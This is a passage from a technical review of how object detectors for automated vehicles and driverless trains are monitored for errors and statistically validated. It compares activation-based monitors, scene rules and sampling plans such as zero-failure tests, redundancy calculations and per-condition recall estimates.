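Because backbone activations also cover the places where the detector draws no box, they are a natural place to look for misses. The broadest comparison of monitors for camera detectors is by Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*. It covers three detectors (FCOS, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8) and two driving datasets, KITTI from Germany and the larger BDD from the United States. Their procedure has four steps:

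1. Train the detector on 60% of the images.
2. Run it on the other 40%, calculate the mAP of each frame, and label the frame an error if its mAP is below 0.5.
3. Use half of these frames to train the monitor. Its input is the output of the backbone's last layer, after the smallest activations have been set to zero.
4. Test the monitor on the other half.

The monitor removes small activations because earlier research on unfamiliar images had found raw activations too cluttered. Suppose four activations are 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 1.3, and the monitor keeps the top quarter. Plain pruning gives 0, 0, 0 and 1.3. One variant replaces each surviving value with the sum of all the original activations divided by the number of survivors, which is 2.0 here. The other multiplies the survivors by a factor of about 4.7 here, which grows with the amount removed. Plain pruning worked best overall, so Yatbaz and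 colleagues used it in the main comparison.

They compared it with raw activations, with pooled activations (the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel), and with a monitor that uses no activations. The last of these receives a short list of numbers about the image and the detector's output, such as the variety of colours, the number of boxes and the average score. These are the results on BDD, with AUROC first and the missed-error rate second:

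| Monitor's input | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and output summary | 0.66, 97% | 0.67, 46% | not tested |
| Pooled activations | 0.84, 20% | 0.83, 35% | 0.77, 32% |
| Raw activations | 0.78, 24% | 0.76, 24% | 0.81, 23% |
| Pruned activations | 0.81, 11% | 0.77, 17% | 0.82, 33% |

Yatbaz and colleagues report that pruning reduced the rate of missed errors on BDD by 9 to 17 percentage points compared with the monitor using pooled activations. Their published rates give reductions of 9 points for FCOS and 18 for Faster R-CNN. Pruning brought no reduction for YOLOv8, where the monitor using raw activations missed the fewest errors.

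The monitor using pruned activations probably misses fewer errors just because it raises more alarms. Pooled activations ranked frames better, with a higher AUROC for both FCOS and Faster R-CNN. The paper does not report false-alarm rates, but they can be estimated from its F1 scores. If half the BDD frames are errors (Yatbaz and colleagues say only that there is no significant imbalance), the false-alarm rate with FCOS is about 40% for pruned activations and 30% for pooled ones. With Faster R-CNN, it is about 38% and 19%. False alarms therefore rise about as much as missed errors fall, and a tester could get much the same effect by lowering the alarm threshold on the simpler monitor, which uses pooled activations.

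The advantage of pruned over raw activations also depends heavily on how much is pruned. With FCOS on BDD, pruning 75% of the activations gave a missed-error rate of 11%, but pruning 70% or 80% gave 23% or 24%, about the same as no pruning. Yatbaz and colleagues chose 75% after trying five settings, and its AUROC and missed-error rate are identical in the trial and the final comparison, which suggests they chose it using the test results. An earlier paper by Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, *Introspection of 2D Object Detection using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, reports a similar 14% reduction, but it also used FCOS on BDD, so it provides little independent confirmation.

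Results on KITTI were mixed. Compared with pooled activations, pruning raised the missed-error rate from 32% to 49% for FCOS, but lowered it from 43% to 36% for Faster R-CNN and from 21% to 8% for YOLOv8. KITTI has about ten good frames for every error, and the FCOS and Faster R-CNN percentages are consistent with only about 100 failing test frames per detector. If so, a single frame changes the rate by about one percentage point.

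The monitor learns to predict low mAP, but a frame can contain a dangerous miss without having low mAP. Yatbaz and colleagues merged all objects into two classes, vehicles and people. If a detector finds every vehicle but only one of three pedestrians, and produces no false boxes, the average precision is 1 for vehicles and 1/3 for people. The mAP is 0.67, so the frame counts as good. Yatbaz and colleagues point to a KITTI frame that was labelled "no error" even though the detector missed a cyclist.

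The monitor's performance also depended on the mAP threshold used to define an error. For YOLOv8 on KITTI, the AUROC was 0.95 when an error meant an mAP below 0.4, but 0.64 when it meant an mAP below 0.7, so the monitor recognised frames with very poor detections much more easily than frames with slightly flawed ones.

### What happens on a different dataset

Yatbaz and colleagues also trained monitors on one dataset and tested them on the other. Here are the average AUROCs over the three detectors and two datasets:

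| Monitor's input | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled activations | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Raw activations | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Pruned activations | 0.83 | 0.52 |

On unfamiliar roads, monitors that used raw or pruned activations predicted errors about as well as chance. Some of them missed no errors, but only because they flagged nearly every frame. Pooled activations remained somewhat informative, perhaps because they discard the layout of the scene. Poor performance on unfamiliar roads is a serious weakness in a safety monitor, since a vehicle most needs warnings when conditions differ from those in the training data.

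Pooling is also faster and produces less data. Preparing the pruned activations took 75 milliseconds per frame and produced 7.9 megabytes, compared with 8 milliseconds and 0.03 megabytes for the pooled ones. The pruned version would have been too slow for 30 frames per second on the test computer.

### Later monitors

*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) replaces the mAP label and counts a frame as an error if the detector misses any object. Its monitor averages each channel in four backbone layers and learns how much weight to give each layer. It has 1.8 million parameters, compared with 11.2 million for the network that reads raw or pruned activations. With Faster R-CNN on KITTI, it reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.79 for raw activations from the last layer and 0.77 for pruned ones. Pruning never reduced missed errors across two detectors and two datasets, and with Faster R-CNN on KITTI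 it raised the missed-error rate from 20% to 46%. This is further reason to doubt that pruning helps in general.

Keser and Knoll also included a baseline that they describe as using only the detector's confidence scores. On KITTI with Faster R-CNN, their monitor scored 0.84 and the baseline 0.74. On BDD, which is larger and more varied, the monitor led by only 0.72 to 0.70 with Faster R-CNN, and the two tied at 0.80 with DETR, a transformer-based detector. If the baseline is described correctly, grey-box access added almost nothing on BDD. But Keser and Knoll call the baseline "SF", the name Yatbaz and colleagues use for pooled activations, so some doubt remains about what it measured.

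TRIM, the lidar monitor, uses the current frame and the three before it, which together cover 1.5 seconds, and summarises each channel with five statistics. A frame counts as an error if the detector misses any road user in a corridor that extends 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. Using four frames instead of one, with the rest of TRIM unchanged, raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.686 to 0.704. Yatbaz and colleagues calculate that the part of TRIM that processes the sequence takes only 0.159 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor.

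TRIM's AUROC of 0.70 is too low for an alarm in traffic. To catch 95% of the frames where the detector fails, it has to flag 75.9% of the other frames too. About 15% of the test frames were failures, so in 1,000 frames TRIM would catch 145 of about 153 failures and raise about 643 false alarms. The same monitor is useful for choosing which frames to label. At a less sensitive setting, it would flag about 279 of the 1,000 frames and catch half of the failures, whereas an annotator choosing at random would have to label about 500 frames to find as many.

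In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) predict whether blur, noise, compression or weather has degraded the image, which is easier than predicting the detector's errors. They train a small network on the detector's backbone features so that different photographs with the same degradation get similar codes. The warning score is the distance between an image's code and the typical code for clean images. Training requires no examples of detector failures.

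This score transfers much better than the error monitors. With YOLOv10, the AUROC for telling damaged images from clean ones was 0.89 for the mildest damage and 0.97 for the worst. On KITTI, without retraining, it was 0.94 to 0.99. It was lower on real weather, at 0.64 to 0.91 depending on the dataset and the weather. Adding artificial weather to the training images raised this range to 0.72 to 0.97.

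Becker and colleagues state that the score does not estimate whether the detections are correct. It could indicate that a vehicle is entering conditions its detector was not designed for, such as dense fog. But a detector may still find every car in a slightly blurred image, and the score would not reveal that the detector had missed a pedestrian in a sharp one.

### Rules that describe failing scenes

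A monitor's alarm identifies a suspicious frame but not what is wrong with it. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, looked for readable descriptions of what goes wrong. They wrote short programs that describe a type of traffic scene and randomise details such as the time, the weather and each car's model, colour and position. They rendered each scene in the video game Grand Theft Auto V and ran the detector SqueezeDet on the image. An image counted as a failure if its F1 score was 0.8 or lower. For example, if the detector finds one of two cars and draws no false boxes, the F1 score is 0.67.

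Two standard rule-learning methods, applied to 950 images of each type of scene, produced rules that separate the detector's failures from its successes. In one type of scene, a car pokes out over a striped traffic island. The best rule for failures covered scenes where the car was within 8.84 metres, was a model called "Pranger", and was in a certain part of the road. The detector failed on 87.2% of 500 new scenes generated to fit this rule, compared with 34.7% of ordinary scenes of that type. The corresponding rule for successes was, in effect, that the car was more than about 11 metres away. Few people would have guessed that the detector did worse on close cars, and a developer can respond by adding training images of them.

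They then tested whether activations led to better rules. They looked for a pattern of active and inactive units in one layer that often accompanied failures, and split the failing images into those with the pattern and those without. The hope was that each group would have a simpler description. They did the same for successes. Kim and colleagues call this white-box, but it uses only activations and is therefore grey-box under the definition used for detectors here. The table gives the percentage of images with the stated result, using the better of the two rule-learning methods in each case:

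| Scene | Failures: no rule | Scene features only | With activations | Successes: no rule | Scene features only | With activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car over a traffic island | 34.7 | 87.2 | 73.0 | 65.3 | 84.3 | 89.4 |
| One car hiding another | 27.7 | 41.8 | 44.9 | 72.3 | 81.1 | 82.3 |
| Cars merging in sun glare | 38.3 | 83.4 | 49.4 | 61.7 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Car cutting in suddenly | 10.4 | 57.3 | 17.6 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 96.2 |

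Activations improved the rules for successes in all four types of scene, though by only about one percentage point in three of them. For failures, which matter more to a tester, they made the best rule worse in three types. Kim and colleagues attribute this to weak patterns, since no failure pattern covered more than 27.6% of the failing images. A detector may fail for several unrelated reasons, and one activation pattern is unlikely to capture them all.

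The failure rules have a similar limitation. They covered so few of the failures in the held-out images (in some cases none) that Kim and colleagues judged them on new images instead. A rule can describe one group of failures accurately and leave most of the others unexplained. The method also requires the position and model of every car, which are available in a simulator but usually not in a road recording. Because the new images came from the same game and camera positions, the results do not show whether the rules would hold on real streets.

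### Do activations add information?

A detector computes its activations from the image, so they cannot contain any information about the scene that the image lacks. In principle, a monitor given only the image could predict errors equally well if it also learned how the detector processes images. In practice, a monitor that takes activations as input may need a smaller network and fewer examples of failures, because the backbone has already extracted many of the relevant features from the image.

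A fair test would train monitors of equal size on the same frames, giving one the image and the other the activations. Yatbaz and colleagues used the same frames for all their monitors, but the monitor without activations received only a short list of numbers, while the one with pruned activations received 7.9 megabytes per frame and used a much larger network. With FCOS and Faster R-CNN, the AUROC was 0.57 to 0.67 for the short list and 0.77 to 0.84 for pruned activations. The difference in size may explain part of this gap. The researchers also did not test the short-list monitor on a different dataset, so the study does not show whether the advantage of grey-box access holds under new conditions.

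Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, come closer to separating the two kinds of information. They predict whether YOLOv8 has missed a person in an everyday photograph and reject the photographs that look unsafe. They then measure the detector's recall on the photographs that remain, with the monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 5%. Some of their monitors use the detector's features, one uses only a description of the image from DINO, a large general-purpose image network, and one compares the two:

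| Monitor's input | Recall on ordinary photographs | Recall on unfamiliar kinds of image |
|---|---|---|
| Detector features (three methods) | 65.1% to 65.5% | 29.8% to 32.8% |
| Image description only | 69.1% | 30.0% |
| Both | 84.5% | 34.2% |

Without a monitor, recall on the ordinary photographs was 64.3%, so detector features alone barely helped. The image description did better, and combining the two did far better than either alone. This suggests that the detector's features contain useful information, but that a monitor needs an independent view of the scene to use it. If DINO's features indicate a person and the detector's do not, the detector has probably missed someone.

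The comparison is still unequal because the combined monitor trains on examples of failures, while the three methods that use detector features only detect unusual images. The combined monitor's lead over the best of these three also shrank to 1.4 percentage points on unfamiliar images, which included sketches, cartoons and bad weather. On the bad-weather images, which are the most relevant to driving, Zimmermann and colleagues report a recall of 71.4% for the combined monitor and 68.3% for the best of the others.

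The results of Becker and colleagues also suggest that training matters more than access to the detector's internal signals. They tested five general methods for spotting unusual inputs, which used the same feature maps as their monitor. On the mildest damage, these methods reached AUROCs of only 0.63 to 0.66, while a network designed to judge image quality, with no access to the detector, reached 0.74. Their monitor reached 0.89 because they had trained it specifically to recognise damage.

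A tester who can ask a supplier for only one internal signal should probably choose pooled activations. They take up little space and reveal less about the network than full feature maps. In the Yatbaz comparison, they did about as well as pruned activations on familiar data and better on unfamiliar data. But an AUROC of 0.61 on a different dataset is still poor, so the tester would need to recheck the monitor on some labelled frames from each new city or season before relying on it.

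## Estimating how often a detector fails

Monitors flag individual frames, but whoever approves the vehicle also needs to know how often the detector fails overall. Testers can estimate this by running the detector on a sample of labelled images and counting the failures. Most of the disagreement is about the sample, including whether testers must look inside the network to know the sample is good enough.

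### Failure probability depends on the roads

A detector might miss one pedestrian in a thousand by day and one in fifty at night, so its overall failure rate depends on how much the vehicle drives at night. Testers therefore define failure probability relative to the operational distribution:

$$p=\sum_x P(x)\,F(x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ occurs in operation, and $F(x)$ is 1 if the detector fails on it and 0 otherwise. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines the failure probability of a whole vehicle in the same way, with driving scenarios as the inputs.

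*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses an imaginary classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs to show how much the distribution of the test data matters. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy on random German photographs would be 90.7%. Both testers measured correctly, but their figures don't describe what a German customer would experience.

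The tester also has to decide what counts as one trial. At 30 frames per second, a detector that fails on one frame in 1,000 fails about every 33 seconds, much more often than one that fails on one pedestrian encounter in 1,000.

### How many passes are enough

If a tester draws $n$ images independently from the operational distribution, a detector with failure probability $p$ has a chance of $(1-p)^n$ of passing every test. To claim with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 0.001, the tester needs enough images that a detector at exactly 0.001 would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

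$$0.999^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}994.2$$

So the detector must pass 2,995 independent tests without a failure. For a small limit $p$, the required number is roughly $3/p$, or about 300 tests for a limit of 1% and 30,000 for 0.01%. The 95% describes the procedure, not the individual detector. A tester who always follows this rule will approve at most 5% of the detectors that do not meet the limit.

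The same formula gives the number of frames needed for a slice of driving conditions. Hüger's risk-based selection contained two night-time frames. If a detector passed both, the tester could conclude only that its failure probability at night was below 0.78. To support a limit of 0.001, the tester would need 2,995 night-time passes.

A test that allows no failures can reject a good detector. A detector that fails on 1 image in 2,000 has half the failure rate allowed by a limit of 0.001, yet it has only a 22% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. A tester could instead run about 4,740 tests and allow one failure, but must decide this before testing starts. Adding tests after a failure until the result looks acceptable makes a bad detector more likely to pass.

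Wiesbrock gives a formula for choosing a sample size that limits both kinds of mistake:

$$n\ge\left(\frac{z_\alpha\,\sigma+z_\beta\,\sigma_0}{p_0-p}\right)^2$$

Here $p_0$ is the highest acceptable failure probability and $p$ is the one the developer expects. The standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result is $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a detector with failure probability $p$ and $\sigma_0=\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$ for one with failure probability $p_0$. The chance of rejecting the first detector is $\alpha$, and the chance of accepting the second is $\beta$. The $z$ values come from the normal distribution. With $p_0=0.001$, $p=0.0005$, $\alpha=20\%$ and $\beta=5\%$, the tester needs about 20,000 images, nearly seven times as many as under the zero-failure rule.

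### The same rule for driving distance

ISO 21448, a car-industry standard, covers hazards that can arise even when nothing in the vehicle has broken. One of its annexes gives a calculation of how far a vehicle with automatic emergency braking must drive in testing to show that it rarely brakes for no reason. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this calculation in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*.

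In the annex's example, unintended braking must be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. The average distance between such collisions is $B=M/A$, where $M$ is the distance all vehicles drive in a year and $A$ is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. If drivers in a country cover 600 billion kilometres a year and have 300,000 rear-end collisions, $B$ is 2 million kilometres. The standard suggests cautious values for $M$ and $A$, and an optional safety factor.

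It then assumes that unintended braking follows a Poisson distribution. With a rate of $\lambda$ events per kilometre, the chance of no event in $\tau$ kilometres is $e^{-\lambda\tau}$. For 95% confidence that the rate is below $1/B$, this chance must be at most 5% when $\lambda=1/B$:

$$\tau\ge-\ln(0.05)\times B\approx 3B$$

The vehicle must therefore drive about 6 million kilometres without braking for no reason, or 12 million with a safety factor of two.

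The Poisson distribution implies that events occur at a constant rate and that one event does not make another more likely. Zhao and colleagues point out that software updates and changing environments can violate these assumptions, but still consider such models a useful approximation. For example, if the developer updates the detector after 5 million kilometres, the rule does not determine how many of those kilometres count as evidence about the updated version.

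The benchmark is stricter than necessary in one way, because unintended braking does not always cause a collision. Betschinske and colleagues note that it is too lenient in another, because emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision. Unintended braking is also easy to count, since everyone in the vehicle notices it. If the detector misses a pedestrian outside the vehicle's path, nobody will know unless someone labels the recording.

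For self-driving vehicles, the same derivation leads to test distances that Betschinske and colleagues call infeasible. They reviewed methods for reducing the distance and concluded that all had substantial gaps and none could fully replace road testing. Zhao and colleagues describe conservative Bayesian inference, which uses prior evidence by considering every prior belief consistent with it and reporting the most pessimistic result. This can reduce the testing needed, but only if the prior evidence is sound.

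### A black-box plan with 367,702 images

*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning et al., 2023) compares a black-box sampling plan with one that uses the network's layers. It covers obstacle classification for driverless freight trains rather than object detection for cars. The network classifies camera images by whether they show an obstacle on the track and, if so, what type. It doesn't output bounding boxes, so IoU can't be calculated. The dangerous error is reporting "no obstacle" when there is one.

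In the black-box plan, the tester draws $n$ independent images of obstacles and calculates the share $\hat p$ that the network misses. The upper limit for the true miss probability is then

$$p\le\hat p+\frac{1}{2n}+z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For 99.9% confidence, $z$ is 3.09. Peleska and colleagues expect a well-trained network to miss about 4% of obstacles and want a margin of at most 0.001, which requires 367,702 images. The network would miss about 14,700 of them, and the tester could then state with 99.9% confidence that the true miss rate is at most 4.1%. Most of the images are needed because the margin is so small, and a margin of 0.01 would require only about 3,800.

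### How redundancy makes a 4% error rate tolerable

A train that overlooked one obstacle in 25 would be unacceptable. Peleska and colleagues use a limit of $10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour and propose to meet it with redundant channels. Each module has two channels with separate cameras, one using a neural network and the other using conventional image processing. If either channel reports an obstacle, the module does too. The train has three modules and stops unless all three report a clear track, so it overlooks an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

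They assume that an obstacle or a badly degraded image occurs twice a day and that each channel misses 4% of them. If the channels fail independently, the probabilities multiply:

| Arrangement | Chance of missing an obstacle | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | $3.3\times10^{-3}$ |
| One module | 0.0016 | $1.3\times10^{-4}$ |
| Two modules | $2.6\times10^{-6}$ | $2.1\times10^{-7}$ |
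| Three modules | $4.1\times10^{-9}$ | $3.4\times10^{-10}$ |

Only the version with three modules meets the limit, by a factor of about 300.

This margin depends on the channels failing independently. Separate cameras, processors and power supplies protect against hardware faults that affect both channels. Fog or snow could blind every camera at once, but Peleska and colleagues expect the sensors to detect and report this. Some obstacles may still be hard for every channel to detect. To rule this out, Peleska and colleagues would identify the pixels on which each channel based its answer and use a chi-squared test to check whether the two sets are statistically independent. If they are not, the developer has to retrain or redesign the network.

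Comparing the pixels that two channels rely on seems to be the wrong way to test whether they fail independently. Two channels that both recognise a car on the track should both rely on the pixels that show it, so the test might find dependence because both work well. Channels that rely on different pixels could still miss the same person in dark clothing.

The margin disappears if even a small fraction of obstacles is hard for every channel. Suppose that every channel misses 31% of the same hard tenth of obstacles and 1% of the rest. Each channel still misses 4% overall, but the probability that all six miss the same obstacle rises to about $0.1\times0.31^6\approx 8.9\times10^{-5}$. This gives $7.4\times10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour, which is 74 times the limit.

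A tester can look for such dependence without internal access by running the channels on the same labelled images and counting the obstacles they miss together. With 367,702 images and a miss rate of 4% per channel, two independent channels should have about 590 misses in common. In the example with hard obstacles, two channels would have about 3,600 misses in common, and all six would have about 33.

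The tester doesn't have to assume that the channels fail independently. If the six channels never all miss on the same image, the zero-failure rule puts the chance of a joint miss below about $8\times10^{-6}$ with 95% confidence. That bound is still about seven times the limit, but 2.5 million images without a joint miss would be enough to meet it.

Redundancy also increases false alarms. The figures in a worked example by Peleska and colleagues imply a false alarm on 4% of images without an obstacle. If all six channels had this rate and erred independently, at least one would raise a false alarm on about 22% of clear images. Peleska and colleagues suggest that better-trained channels might allow a two-out-of-three vote among modules, which would cause fewer unnecessary stops.

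The alternative to redundancy is a single network with an extremely low error rate. Measuring that rate by counting failures would take far too many images. Shi and colleagues, as cited by Peleska and colleagues, estimate about $10^{13}$ images for an error rate of $10^{-12}$. They propose estimating the rate in stages instead. The tester first estimates how often the network comes moderately close to an error, then what fraction of those cases come closer still, and so on. Six stages with a probability of 0.01 each multiply to $10^{-12}$, and each stage needs far fewer images. Peleska and colleagues respond that redundant channels make such a low rate unnecessary.

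### A plan based on the network's layers

Peleska and colleagues prefer a second plan, which divides all possible images into equivalence classes. Two images belong to the same class if a path of straight lines through image space connects them and the network's answer stays the same all the way along it. The plan has five steps:

1. Calculate the classes of the training and validation images from the mappings between the network's layers.
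2. Sort the classes by result, such as "obstacle found", "obstacle missed" or "false alarm".
3. Draw random test images in batches, each large enough to include at least one image from every known class. If an image belongs to a new class, add that class to the list.
4. Calculate the average miss rate $\bar p$ over $w$ batches and its standard deviation $\bar\sigma$. The upper limit is $\bar p+t\,\bar\sigma/\sqrt{w}$, where $t$ comes from Student's distribution and depends on the confidence required.
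5. Make an allowance $p_*$ for images from classes that nobody has seen yet, and count all of them as misses.

The miss probability is then approximately

$$p\approx\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{missed}}p_c+p_*$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that an image belongs to class $c$. Peleska and colleagues estimate $p_*$ by simulation, but the zero-failure rule illustrates the idea. If 300,000 random images include none from a new class, unseen classes make up less than 0.001% of images, with 95% confidence.

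The paper illustrates the plan with invented figures because no public collection of railway obstacles was available. Ten types of obstacle, with at most two present at once, give 55 combinations. Each combination has three error classes for misses and three for false alarms, for a total of 330, each with a probability of about 0.00012. A batch would need about 72,000 images for a 95% chance of including every class, so five batches would use about as many images as the whole black-box plan. At least with these figures, knowing the layers would not save much labelling.

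Peleska and colleagues call this plan grey-box. Under the definition used here, it is white-box, because the mappings between layers contain the trained weights. A black-box tester could run the network at many points along a line between two images, but could not rule out that the answer changes between those points.

They tried it only on a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Digits stood in for obstacles, and images of random noise stood in for an empty track. The network missed 6 of the 60,000 training images (0.01%) and 52 of the 10,000 test images (0.52%). Networks usually make fewer errors on the images they were trained on, so a list of classes that starts from training data may leave out many classes in which the network fails.

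### Must a tester look inside to get independent samples?

Peleska and colleagues argue that no black-box plan can justify its samples:

1. The upper limit is valid only if the test images are independent.
2. Testers choose images by human categories, such as people, cars and fallen trees.
3. The network may group images quite differently, so two obstacles that look unrelated to a person may be nearly the same case for the network.
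4. Testers who do not know the network's structure therefore cannot show that their images are independent, or that the images exercise all of the relevant units and connections.

This objection is valid for a test set assembled by hand. A thousand obstacles may amount to only 50 different cases for the network, and the formula would then give too strong a guarantee.

With random sampling, however, independence depends on how the tester draws the images, not on how the network processes them. If the tester draws each image at random from the operational distribution, regardless of earlier draws, then every image has the same probability $p$ of causing a failure, and the results are independent. This is true of any network, and would be true even of a table of memorised answers. Similarly, two randomly chosen voters in an opinion poll are independent draws even if they vote the same way for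 the same reasons.

Random sampling can estimate the failure probability $p$ without exercising every unit in the network. If some part of the network causes failures on 1% of real images, the chance that 2,995 random images all avoid it is about $10^{-13}$. If it causes failures on one image in a million, the test will probably miss it, but it adds only a millionth to $p$. Zhao and colleagues point out that coverage criteria do not give an estimate of the remaining risk, so even full neuron coverage would leave $p$ unknown.

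The layer-based plan also needs random sampling. Its batches consist of randomly selected images, and its class probabilities will be wrong unless those images represent real operation. A tester who can draw such images can already use the black-box limit.

Internal access may be more useful when conditions change. Peleska and colleagues follow a safety standard that counts a right answer as an error if the network reached it for the wrong reason. Their example is a network that recognises a hat only because there is a face underneath. If nearly all hats in operation are on heads, random test images would hardly reveal this flaw, and the measured failure probability would be correct until hats on tables became common. Similarly, if a train in service kept encountering images from unknown classes, its operator would have a warning that the test images no longer represented the line.

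### Rare conditions, video frames and large networks

Random sampling solves this problem only where testers can do it. Fleet recordings come from particular cities, seasons and routes, and developers may have saved mainly the interesting parts. Rare conditions can also be absent by chance. If dense smoke occurs in one draw out of 10,000, there is a 74% chance that 2,995 draws include none. Even a valid upper limit of 0.001 on the failure rate is compatible with a detector that fails every time there is smoke, if smoke makes up less than 0.1% of the distribution.

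Video frames are the most obvious threat to independence. At 30 frames per second, a camera records 2,995 frames in 100 seconds, and they may all show the same few pedestrians. A standard correction estimates how many independent images a set of clips is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of frames per clip and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a clip. With 100 clips of 30 frames and a correlation of 0.9, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 111 independent images. If the detector passes on all of them, the tester can claim a failure probability below about 2.7%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent images would support. It is safer to count each encounter with a pedestrian as one trial and collect 2,995 encounters. Even these encounters may not be fully independent if they were all recorded on one rainy afternoon.

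It also remains unclear whether anyone can calculate equivalence classes for a modern detector. A full-HD colour frame has nearly 8,000 times as many values as one of the digit images that Peleska and colleagues used. A detector also returns a list of boxes whose positions vary continuously, so someone would have to define when two outputs count as the same. Peleska and colleagues expect colour to be the only real increase in mathematical complexity when they move from digits to real obstacles, and they don't consider it a problem. Wiesbrock, discussing a method that matches theirs, doubts that it can be meaningfully applied to more complex recognition systems, and objects that it assumes the training and validation data are complete and representative.

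### Modelling the conditions and reweighting the tests

Wiesbrock proposes a black-box method that builds the operational distribution explicitly. Engineers first list the elements of the operational design domain, such as weather, track and road users, and divide each into categories. They then estimate how often each category occurs and describe how the categories depend on each other, for example that fewer pedestrians go out in the rain. An algorithm uses this information to calculate the probability of every combination of categories. Testers draw combinations at random according to these probabilities and find or simulate a matching scene for each.

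Engineers should keep dividing the categories until the detector is about equally likely to fail on any scene within a combination. This requirement is weaker than that of Peleska and colleagues, whose classes contain only images that get the same answer. Wiesbrock admits that engineers can hardly meet even this weaker requirement systematically, but argues that a rough model is better than none. Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments, rough statistical models worked significantly better than combinatorial test sets, which ignore how often conditions occur.

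The model can also rescue tests that someone has already run. If $f_c$ is the share of test images in combination $c$ on which the detector failed, and $P(c)$ is how often that combination occurs in operation, then

$$\hat p=\sum_c P(c)\,f_c$$

Suppose a detector misses 8 of 800 pedestrians by day and 20 of 200 at night. The raw miss rate is 2.8%. For a delivery vehicle that meets 60% of its pedestrians at night, the reweighted rate is $0.4\times1\%+0.6\times10\%=6.4\%$. This estimate depends mostly on the 200 night-time pedestrians, so its standard error is 1.3 percentage points. It would have been 0.8 if the tester had drawn 400 pedestrians by day and 600 at night. Reweighting also requires some tests in every combination of conditions that occurs in operation, so it can't correct for a test set that has no images with smoke.

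Zhao and colleagues likewise conclude that tests chosen by scenario can support an estimate of the remaining risk if the tester accounts for how often scenarios occur, both across categories and within them. For example, if the 200 night-time tests came from a search for failures, their 10% miss rate would be too high for ordinary nights. Reweighting by time of day would not correct it, because that adjusts only for how common night driving is, not for how common each night-time scenario is.

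They also conclude that neither searching for failures nor random driving always improves safety more. In a study they cite of large IBM software systems, over 60% of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing many such faults may reduce risk less than repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years, which random driving is more likely to find.

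### CUBICS: a separate estimate for each situation

A detector can meet a requirement on average and still fail badly for some people or in some conditions. Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that must miss at most one person in $10^8$. If it misses 1 in $10^{10}$ people with light skin and 2 in $10^8$ with dark skin, and the two groups are the same size, it roughly meets the requirement on average but misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. The tester therefore has to show that the detector meets the limit for each group separately.

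Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, present a method that keeps a separate estimate for each situation, such as a rainy night. If a detector has found $r$ people in a situation and missed $s$, the estimated recall $E$ and the uncertainty $u$ are

$$E=\frac{r+aW}{r+s+W},\qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

where $a$ is a prior guess and $W$ is the weight of that guess. With their settings, $a=0.5$ and $W=2$, this amounts to adding one success and one failure to the counts. The method needs only the detector's boxes, labels, and a record of the conditions.

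They trained YOLOv12 on the BDD driving images and tested it on the 10,000 validation images. Each labelled person was one trial:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

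The overall figure barely reflects recall in fog at dawn or dusk because only 22 of the 24,650 people appear in those conditions. If the 22 results are independent, a 95% confidence interval for recall there runs from about 8% to 45%, so the detector is very probably worse in such fog. But the 22 people may come from only a few photographs, which would weaken the evidence. Herd and colleagues recommend collecting more data for these conditions or restricting the vehicle's use in them.

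CUBICS can also combine the estimates for each situation into one figure, weighted by how often each situation occurs. The combined recall is again 65.3%, as expected, because the weights come from the same test images. Its uncertainty is about 21 times that of the simple total because it includes the uncertainty about rare situations and about how often they occur. The formula for $u$ gives this much uncertainty for about 1,150 people, instead of the 24,650 in the simple total. The margin is roughly 3 percentage points either way instead of 0.6. For a fleet in a foggier city, the tester could keep the estimates for each situation and change the weights.

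Very small samples remain a problem. The test set contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS gives a recall of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67. This is more sensible than the raw figure of 0%, but it mostly reflects the prior. In fog at dawn or dusk, changing the prior from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the estimated recall from 21.7% to 28.3%, but the same change made almost no difference on clear days.

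Wrong weather labels can make the estimates too optimistic. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved some clear-day results into the two bad-weather situations they examined, the estimates for those situations became more optimistic. The effect was larger in fog at dawn, which had few correctly labelled results to offset the wrong ones.

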